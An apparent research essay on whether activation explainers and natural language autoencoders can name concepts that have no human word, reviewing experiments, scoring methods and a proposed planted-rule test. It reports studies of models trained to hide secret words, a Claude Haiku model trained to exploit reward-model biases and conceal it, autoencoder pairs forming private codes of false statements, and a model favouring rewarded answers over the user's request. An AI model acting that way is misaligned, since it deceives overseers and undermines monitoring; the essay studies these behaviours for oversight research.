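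A reporter could get every training question right either as a "direct translator", which works out the answer from what the predictor represents, or as a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong. If the people who label the training data make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it repeats the mistake.

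An explainer that gives nearest-concept labels behaves like a human simulator, since it writes what a person would probably call the activation. Language models may be especially likely to learn this behavior, because pretraining taught them to predict what people write.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favor the direct translator and find a possible failure in each. One is to penalize complicated reporters. The complexity of a human simulator depends only on how people think, but a direct translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, so the penalty would favor the human simulator when the concepts are strangest. Another is to let people adopt whichever concepts best predict the video, but those concepts might not include "diamond", and then nobody could answer the original question. A third is to reward reporters whose answers vary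 more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* point out that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

These are worst-case arguments, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. But even a direct translator would give true answers to questions people already understand, such as where the diamond is, and wouldn't name alien concepts. If the predictor tracked something about the vault that people have no concept of, the direct translator might use it to answer a question about the diamond without mentioning it.

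### When training teaches an oracle to leave something out

Supervised training can make an oracle worse at naming the concept it encounters most. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from those copies, using the same training data each time. The oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model was the worst of these oracles at finding the word "leaf".

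| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Oracle named the exact word | Oracle named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The table covers models trained only on the hinting game. When the models had also learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

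A probe could still detect the secret word in an oracle's late layers even when it ranked low among the oracle's possible outputs. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability more than removing them from other layers. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

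The experiment didn't identify the exact cause. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the trace of "leaf" because nearly all the training activations carried it, but the correct answers had nothing to do with leaves. Training answers wouldn't mention an alien concept either, even if it occurred often in the activations. Training might therefore teach an oracle to leave the concept out, which is worse than never teaching it to name the concept. The comparison is imperfect because an alien concept would probably be active on only some inputs. The experiment also covered only one base model and five words.

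Autoencoders may avoid this problem because their training rewards them for describing whatever is in an activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave autoencoders the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further training on such differences helped even with models left out of that training.

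### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders as follows:

1. For the warm start, they cut texts off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summary of the text from this activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.
2. They then collected new activations, this time without summaries, and had the verbalizer write explanations of them.
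3. They adjusted the reconstructor so that the activations it rebuilt from these explanations came closer to the originals.
4. At the same time, they used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, to train the verbalizer. An explanation earned more when the reconstructor could rebuild the activation more accurately from it.
5. They also subtracted a drift penalty from the reward, which grew as the verbalizer's choice of words moved away from what it would have written after the warm start.

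They repeated steps 2 to 5 many times. If h is an activation scaled to length 1, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activation, the training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the training steps added roughly the same amount, so progress slowed. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

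After the warm start, this training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, so it could in principle reward an accurate description of a concept that no human holds. It can also produce explanations that nobody thought to ask for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations had already referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Although the finding was a surprise, the explanations expressed a familiar idea, that the user's first language is Russian.

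The warm start also gives the verbalizer many human categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text and to list the four or five most important features. They suggested ten kinds of feature, including grammar, genre, tone and the direction of a story or argument. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully.

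### Why the explanations stay in English

The reconstruction score doesn't require explanations to be readable or true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows only that a text identifies an activation, which it can do even if it describes the activation wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a similar method, developed independently by Slava Chalnev, picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the two models were working together as intended, not that the descriptions were good.

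In some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as variance explained rose. The warm start and the drift penalty now keep the explanations readable, but they also keep the verbalizer close to the kind of description that Claude wrote, so it may stick to familiar names even for unfamiliar concepts. A verbalizer trained without these restrictions might represent such concepts more accurately, but in a code that nobody could read.

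A code can also look like ordinary English. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on made-up stories and market scenes whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes made of false statements that the reconstructor relied on to rebuild the activation. When Dingeto gave the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor, the share of statements in the coded parts that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor still relied on true statements, so the coded words had taken on meanings that only the original pair shared. Training had freed the verbalizer from the inherited meanings of some words but made its explanations less useful to people.

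Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in the autoencoders for Claude. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly. But these changes would probably leave a false name in place, so the tests could miss a code based on names.

### How strongly the penalty favors usual descriptions

The effect of the drift penalty is easiest to see if we suppose that training finds the best possible balance between reward and drift. The verbalizer then maximizes

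average reward − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best verbalizer gives each description a probability of

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

As in Bayes' rule, a description that was unlikely at the start has to make up for it by fitting better.

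Suppose that after the warm start the verbalizer writes a common label with probability 10⁻² and an exact but unusual description with probability 10⁻¹². Suppose also that the reward is variance explained and that the exact description earns 0.2 more. The exact description becomes more likely than the label only if exp(0.2/β) exceeds 10¹⁰, so β must be below 0.2/23.03, or about 0.0087.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of the exact description against the common label |
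|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 to 450,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 21 |
| 0.0087 | about even |
| 0.005 | 24 million to 1 |

A fairly small change in β can therefore determine which description training favors. The limit on β also depends on how long the exact description is and how much it increases the reward. If the description needed another forty words, and each extra word made it ten times less likely, β would have to be below about 0.0017. If the original description's reward were only 0.02 higher than the common label's, perhaps because the concept made up a small part of the activation, the limit would fall to 0.00087.

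Bazzani and Mossing set their penalty at 0.01, but we can't compare this directly with the example because their training method rescales rewards. It samples eight explanations for each activation and divides differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 0.05, a gap of 0.2 would become 4, and the limit on β would rise to about 0.17. A penalty of 0.01 would then be far too weak to keep the explainer using the common label.

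Finding the exact description may be harder than overcoming the penalty, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen explanations that the verbalizer writes. Each of Bazzani and Mossing's baseline runs produced about a million explanations (500 rounds of 256 activations, with eight explanations per activation). If the verbalizer had a 10⁻¹² probability of writing the exact description each time, the chance of it appearing even once in a run would be about one in a million, even if every activation contained the concept.

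The verbalizer might still learn the complete description gradually. If "early apology" scored slightly better than "apology", training would make it more common, and "apology before the bad news" would then be a smaller change. But each intermediate description has to score better than the last. If only the complete description scored better, training would probably never find it.

### What survives from the warm start

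Researchers tested this in 2026 by altering the example descriptions for an autoencoder of Qwen2.5-7B. In one experiment, every description ended with the remark that Carthage must be destroyed, a line associated with the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 rounds, or 12% of the training. In another experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned Carthage. The researchers think training removed the remarks because they took up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

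This is good evidence that training can remove habits the verbalizer picked up in the warm start. But a nearest-concept label does help the reconstructor, because it is right in many cases, so training puts much less pressure on the verbalizer to drop it.

The researchers also had Claude write descriptions that were related to the text but false. For a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the text traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. An autoencoder that started from these descriptions explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the claims in that autoencoder's final explanations plausible, meaning true of the text. The figure for the normal autoencoder was 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

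The reconstructor may not have used the false claims. Even in its false descriptions, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the final paragraph, which covers the last token, seems to matter most. An autoencoder trained on only that paragraph reached 0.67. The experiment also used a small, older model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. Still, if training for reconstruction often fails to correct plainly false claims, we can't rely on it to correct a label that is nearly right.

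### Changing the reward or the target model

An extra reward can influence which words an autoencoder uses without making reconstruction worse. The experimenter who had swapped names and topics in explanations also tried rewarding a verbalizer for names and numbers that appeared in the source text. *Anthropic’s NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated… until I fixed the reward* reports that the share of these details found in the text rose from 12% to 42% over 800 steps, while variance explained stayed at about 0.42. If we could score how well a description fits an unfamiliar concept, training might improve the description too. But this reward relied on exact matches in the source text, which wouldn't work for a concept that has no name.

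Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to judge whether claims were accurate. They told it to ignore claims it couldn't check, such as those about the model's inner state. An accurate description of an alien concept could easily be uncheckable and so receive no reward. When they applied this kind of reward throughout training, explanations became vaguer and more hedged, so they limited it to the last 50 rounds.

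Longer training doesn't reliably help either. Across Bazzani and Mossing's 12 runs, scores on every test they tracked improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, explanations got worse at revealing when a book was written and at mentioning a plausible method for a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to auditors with information more useful for rebuilding activations.

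Quoting the text an activation came from is one way to rebuild it without naming any concept. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions, its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A quotation avoids a misleading label, but the reader still has to work out which part of it matters to the model.

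Dingeto changed the target model instead, adding small predictors during its training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the made-up scenes, newly trained verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the verbalizers got 44% to 46% right, compared with almost none without the change. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't reveal unknown concepts.

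### Does a copy explain the target better than an outsider?

A copy of the target model already has the target's concepts, while another model may not. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether the copy can therefore explain the target more accurately than other models can, an advantage called privileged access. The researchers trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B represents. The first column of scores below shows how closely each label matched an existing one, as judged by a language model, with 100 as a perfect match. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted the target's internal responses to text, as a correlation.

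| Explainer | Match with existing labels | Correlation for whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70 | 0.21 |

The larger Llama did worse than the copy, even with its best setup. But the close relative did about as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. Copies were also better at predicting the effects of changing an activation. Qwen3-8B's predictions of its own results were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of Qwen's results.

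*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. It uses an adapter, a small trained network that converts one model's activations into inputs another model can use. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B answered questions about Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama did, scoring 0.274 for overlap with the correct answers compared with Llama's 0.286. The questions were about the text Llama had processed, such as its main topic or someone's profession. Both models already had these concepts, so the adapter mainly had to convert the activations into a format Qwen could use.

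Neither study tested a concept that only the target had. A copy of the target should have a larger advantage for such a concept, because an adapter can't rely on the outsider already knowing it. But the copy also has the target's English, so it could have the concept and still have no word for it. Kuhn described the same gap between learning a language and translating it.

### Naming a planted bias

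The most impressive case of an autoencoder naming something outside its own training comes from a staged audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to behave badly. The researchers first trained it on artificial documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

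The researchers trained an autoencoder for this model on general text only, with none of the documents about the biases. Its explanations still referred to reward model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt had nothing to do with either. An AI agent that could question the model and read these explanations discovered why the model behaved as it did, without searching the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't help. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward model bias.

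The verbalizer wasn't limited to concepts from the warm start or its later training texts. But the results depended on the layer, and explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

This doesn't show that the verbalizer could name an alien concept. The target was trained on English text about reward model bias, and the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it already had the concept and a name for it. A harder test would use a target that had learned an unfamiliar pattern only from examples, with no document describing it.

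## Would the usual tests catch a wrong but close label?

Researchers rarely know the right description of a feature, so they usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In the method OpenAI introduced for GPT-2 XL, a second language model is given the label and a text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In a simpler test, called detection, the second model predicts only whether a text will activate the feature.

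These tests can catch a badly wrong label, but whether they catch a slightly wrong one depends mostly on which texts they use.

### A label that is right 99.7% of the time

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, and an explainer labels it "sarcasm". Of the 10,000 texts, 90 are sarcastic, and the feature is active on 80 of those. The label is wrong about 30 texts, because the feature is inactive on 10 sarcastic texts and active on 20 that aren't sarcastic.

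| Measure | Score of "sarcasm" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all texts the label gets right | 9,970 / 10,000 = 99.7% |
| Precision: share of sarcastic texts on which the feature is active | 80 / 90 = 89% |
| Recall: share of active texts that are sarcastic | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Overlap: texts in both groups, divided by texts in either | 80 / 110 = 73% |
| Share of the 20 strongest cases that are sarcastic | possibly 100% |

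Accuracy is almost useless here, because a label that fitted no texts would still score 99%. Looking only at the strongest cases can also mislead. If researchers instead picked 20 texts at random from all 100 active ones, there would be a less than 1% chance that all 20 were sarcastic.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that looking only at strongly active inputs measures only recall. If a neuron is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not of other animals, the label "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" has perfect precision although it is too narrow. The researchers tested 18 scoring measures by making correct labels artificially narrower or broader and checking whether the scores fell. Only five measures passed, including correlation and the overlap measure in the table. Correlation failed when they calculated it from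 the strongest cases plus some random ones.

OpenAI's score used a sample of that kind, with five texts containing top activations and five random texts. In the sarcasm example, five random texts have a 1.5% chance of including any of the label's 30 mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the label would probably get a perfect score because few random texts contain "2001".

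They also tested 300 of OpenAI's labels more thoroughly, chosen from the 0.6% of neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases the label covered, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They then searched a large body of text for anything else that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence. Labels with higher original scores did no better. These labels are old and describe single neurons, so the percentages probably don't apply to current tools, but any test that samples texts in the same way has the same weakness.

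Two kinds of text would expose the error in the sarcasm example without anyone having to guess the right concept first. One is a random sample of the texts that activate the feature, including those that activate it weakly. The other is sarcastic text from varied sources, since 20 random sarcastic texts have a 93% chance of including at least one that doesn't activate the feature.

### When the scorer shares the mistake

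The test checks the scorer's predictions against recorded activations, so a wrong label can fail even if the scorer learned the same vocabulary as the explainer. But the shared vocabulary can also keep the test from revealing the error. If a language model writes the sarcastic test texts, it will probably write typical ones, on which the feature is active. If a language model decides whether an odd text that activates the feature counts as sarcasm, it may apply the word too broadly, as the explainer did. And a scorer that compares several labels can't pick the right description if the explainer never wrote it.

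The right description may even score lower than the wrong one. Suppose the exact rule takes a paragraph to state, and a scorer trying to apply it picks 100 texts, of which only 70 are correct. The rule then gets 70% for both precision and recall, lower than "sarcasm" on both, so anyone choosing between the two by score would keep the wrong label.

Feldhus and Kopf raise a more general version of this problem. The scorer is an opaque language model, so we can't easily tell whether a high score reflects a good description or the scorer's skill at matching patterns. A high score also doesn't show that the model being explained learned the concept, since even labels for random networks can score well.

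### Picking out an activation is not describing it

A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score shows only that a description picks out the right activation, so a description with a wrong detail can still score well. Similarly, if you ask a friend to collect the black suitcase with the red ribbon, they will probably bring the right one even if the ribbon is orange.

A description can also be true but explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld use the example of a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The Lone Star State" refers to Texas, but it doesn't explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

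In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested how well a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately, using one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test gave the reconstructor an activation's true description and an alternative, and counted whichever produced the closer match to the activation as the winner. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the true description won all 320 comparisons.

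The alternatives in the second test were copies of the true description with one claim changed. For example, one changed the topic of the user's question from trademark to copyright. The true description won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. If the success rate and spread stayed the same, about 60 conversations would be enough to rule out chance. Changing two or four claims instead of one didn't clearly raise the success rate.

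The study also measured how much each kind of change increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one. Making one claim false increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that left every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstruction score penalized harmless rewording about 30 times as much as a false claim.

The test favored the autoencoder in some ways, because the comparison used the real activation, which a person reading an explanation never sees, and the reconstructor had trained alongside the verbalizer. But it may also have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage by treating the verbalizer's own text as the true description. In earlier tests of released autoencoders, most of their specific claims had no support in the source text. If the original claim was already false, there would be no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor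 it, which would push the result toward 50%.

The study covered only one saved version of one autoencoder. A reader could check every changed claim against the conversation, such as the topic of the user's question, so the reconstructor may do better or worse on claims about what the model is computing or planning. The study also didn't test whether a model that read only the conversation would have picked out the false claims more easily.

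Dingeto reached a similar result by another method, changing 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a released autoencoder, also for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Both studies examined an autoencoder for the same small model, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

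If these results hold more widely, reconstruction scores will rarely expose a label that names the nearest familiar concept instead of the right one. "Sarcasm" and the right description may differ in only one claim, and the rest of the explanation would still identify the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests training autoencoders on pairs of true and false descriptions. That could help with familiar concepts, but nobody could supply the true description of an alien one.

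### Rewording and editing a description

The October study also tested for private codes by having another model reword each description without changing its meaning. The median rewording moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of a different activation would have. But about one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

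A nearest-concept label would pass this test easily, since "sarcasm" and "mocking irony" mean nearly the same thing.

Causal edits are a more demanding test, because researchers change something inside the model and check what it does next. In the rabbit-to-mouse edit, which worked about half the time, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". Some new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

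In another test, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number even though the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't insert the word "odd", so it wasn't simply making that word more likely. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the edit may have worked like a new instruction. The result shows that the edited state affects the choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards.

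These edits are a weak test of whether a label is only approximately right, because anything that both the original and edited descriptions leave out is largely absent from the difference between the two rebuilt activations. In the earlier example of a language with two words, an edit could move an activation along the two directions that have words but would leave the part along the third unchanged. The model might then switch from rabbits to mice as predicted even if the original description had left out something with no name.

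A better causal test would use a case where two descriptions predict different behavior. Researchers ran such a test on the Dallas question by replacing a feature labeled "Texas" with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", as the labels predicted. To test the label "sarcasm", they would strengthen the feature in the exceptional cases, such as sincere compliments, and see whether the model began to treat them as sarcastic. Huang and colleagues ran causal tests on OpenAI's neuron labels, for example by swapping a neuron's value while GPT-2 XL completed "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their labels described.

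### What the rebuilt activation leaves out

The reconstruction score can't show whether the unexplained part of an activation includes a concept without a name. It is also a poor guide to how informative the explanations are. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for the two Haiku models but did best on four of five tests of informativeness. The autoencoder that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one.

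The score is also an average, so a wrong label for a rare concept may barely affect it. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of activations, and the part with no name accounts for a third of the variance in each of those activations. Describing that part perfectly would raise the overall score by only about 0.003.

Researchers could learn more from what the reconstructions miss than from the reconstruction score. They could collect every activation that an explainer labels "sarcasm" and subtract the reconstructed version from each. Differences that were mostly noise would point in many directions, so if they kept pointing in the same direction, the description would be consistently leaving something out. Researchers could then test whether that direction affects the model's behavior. The missing part might still be familiar, since the reconstructor could also make the same error every time.

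### Does a description add anything to the text?

An explainer might infer roughly what the target's input text was and then describe that text as a person would. In that case, it would give the same familiar label whatever concept the target was using.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that read activations answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the ordinary model when it read only the text. With Ministral-8B, the averages were 61% from activations and 68% from text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations. On most of the tasks, another model could answer about as well from the reconstructed text as the explainer could from the activations.

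In the next experiment, the explainer had information that the target lacked. It often used that information to answer questions about the target. Explainers could make the same mistake with concepts, by naming the one they would use themselves instead of the one the target used.

More recent explainers add information in some cases, as the secret-word tests showed. Bazzani and Mossing also injected 58 concepts into a model's activations and checked whether explanations mentioned them. The standard autoencoder's explanations mentioned them more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. An explainer can therefore miss a concept because it is reading the wrong layer, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the concept has no name.

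Some information may not be available to explainers. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's explanation whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 rounds of training, or when the autoencoder could read more layers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

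A useful control is to get one label from a model that reads the activations and another from an equally capable model that reads only the text. If both write "sarcasm", the label may be right, but it isn't evidence that the explainer found the concept in the activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier by using two models. The first reconstructs the source text from an activation, and the second answers questions using only the reconstruction. Researchers can then see whether information was missing from the reconstruction or lost when the second model answered. But the training rewards the first model for recovering the source text, so a concept that the target model had added would probably be lost.

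### Can an explainer report that nothing fits?

An explainer would do much less harm if it expressed low confidence whenever no familiar label fitted well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure the confidence of four oracles that had to name a secret word. A well-calibrated oracle is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

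Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. An oracle gave two answers about a model whose secret word was "blue", one right and one wrong, and its stated confidence was 100% for both. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated method was to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer came up. This gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

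Giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words worked even better, and more than doubled accuracy in some cases. Torrielli and colleagues think this is because, without the list, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer.

None of this shows that an oracle would have low confidence about an unfamiliar concept, because the right answer was always an ordinary word. An oracle that always calls a feature "sarcasm" would score 20 out of 20 for consistency, even if the label were wrong. Restricting the oracle to a list of candidates could also inflate its confidence. Suppose the right concept isn't on the list, and the oracle gives "sarcasm" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the other 19 candidates 1 in 100,000. The method rescales these numbers to add up to 1, which gives "sarcasm" a confidence of 84%.

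Adding "none of these" to the list might help, but researchers would need examples where it was the right answer to calibrate it. They could create these by planting unfamiliar concepts in a model.

### A test with a planted rule

In a direct test, researchers would train a target model to use a rule that has a known definition but no English word, then see whether an explainer described the rule or named the closest familiar concept. A brief search found no published experiment of this kind. Dingeto's made-up stories and market scenes come closest, but each fact in them could be stated in ordinary words.

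The experiment could work as follows:

1. **Choose a family of rules.** The simplest might be "the message mentions money or a date, but not both". Longer rules would replace "a date" with a list of four, eight or sixteen unrelated things, such as a city or an animal, with no message mentioning more than one of them. The closest familiar concept is "messages about money".
2. **Keep the familiar label equally good throughout.** The researchers would adjust how often each thing appears so that "money" always has the same precision and recall, such as the 89% and 80% in the sarcasm example. Only the length of the definition would then change.
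3. **Teach the rule by example.** The target would learn to end its reply with "Regards" if the rule applied and "Best wishes" if it didn't. No training text would state the rule.
4. **Check what the target learned.** It should choose the right ending for new messages, including those where "money" gives the wrong answer. The researchers should also find the activations that carry the rule and show that changing them changes the ending.
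5. **Ask for descriptions.** A labeling model would see messages that activate the feature, and an oracle would answer a question about what determines the ending. An autoencoder describes one activation at a time, so a reader would have to infer a rule from many of its explanations.
6. **Test the descriptions on the exceptions.** People or a separate model would use each description to predict the endings of messages where the rule and "money" disagree. The correct rule would get all of these right and "money" would get them all wrong.

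The people or model making the predictions should also try the task with the correct definition. If they can't apply the 16-item version, their results at that length can't be used to judge the explainer. A second target, trained on the plain rule "mentions money", would show whether the explainer can tell the two targets apart. A model that sees only the messages and their endings would show whether the rule can be worked out without activations.

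If an explainer described short rules correctly but switched to "money" for long ones, that would suggest that long definitions are at a disadvantage. For an autoencoder, the researchers could then weaken the drift penalty and see whether the switch happened at a longer rule. If the explainer wrote "money" even for the shortest rule, length alone couldn't be the reason, since "money or a date, but not both" is easy to write. If it described every rule correctly, explainers would be better at describing unfamiliar concepts than the renaming argument predicts, at least for rules made of familiar parts.

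The design's main limitation is that researchers can only plant rules they can define, so each rule is a new combination of familiar parts, as "grue" is. A model might also build a concept from parts that are themselves unfamiliar, and success on planted rules wouldn't show that an explainer could describe it. A rule learned in brief extra training may also leave a clearer trace in activations than a concept learned gradually, which would make the test easier than the real task.

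## Can new words or worked examples carry a concept that has no name?

When people lack a word for something, they often coin one or give examples until someone understands. Researchers have taught language models new words for patterns in text, and have used examples to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero that nobody had named. Both methods need examples of a concept but no description of it, so nobody has to write the correct answers, as someone must when training activation oracles.

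### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Their method has six steps:

1. **Freeze the model.** None of its existing numbers change, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.
2. **Add one word.** A model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new entry and start it as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of "single" or "accurate".
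3. **Collect examples.** Each example has a question that ends by asking for a certain kind of answer, with the new word in place of the adjective. It comes with one answer that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give.
4. **Train only the new embedding.** Training adjusts it until the word makes the model favor the answers that show the concept.
5. **Ask the model what the word means.** No training example contains a definition, so the model has to produce one from what the embedding has learned.
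6. **Run the plug-in test.** The researchers replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and check whether the answers change in the same way.

To use this method on an unfamiliar concept, researchers would need only a way to sort examples. For example, if a feature is active on some answers and not on others, they could train a new word on the answers that activate the feature, without knowing what those answers have in common.

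In these experiments, however, Gemma could respond to requests that used the new word but couldn't write the word itself. An explainer that learned a word this way therefore couldn't use it in a description.

### How much survives translation into English

Hewitt and colleagues trained seven words, each on answers to 700 questions, and tested them on 100 other questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers:

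share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a statement answer", Gemma's average fell to 7.0, which closed 86% of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
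|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Descriptions several sentences long did nearly as well as the trained words, while single words did much worse. Without the single-sentence concept, the first synonyms would average only 15%. This is some evidence that short labels lose information that sentences can keep. But English has good single words for most of these concepts, such as "flattering" and "brief". Gemma gave "unmatched" and "exact" instead, so the low scores reflect its choice of synonyms more than the limits of what one word can express.

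That choice seems to depend partly on the word's initial embedding. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training had given both words new effects, but Gemma still described them partly by their old meanings. An explainer could make the same mistake if training changed how it used a word more than how it defined it.

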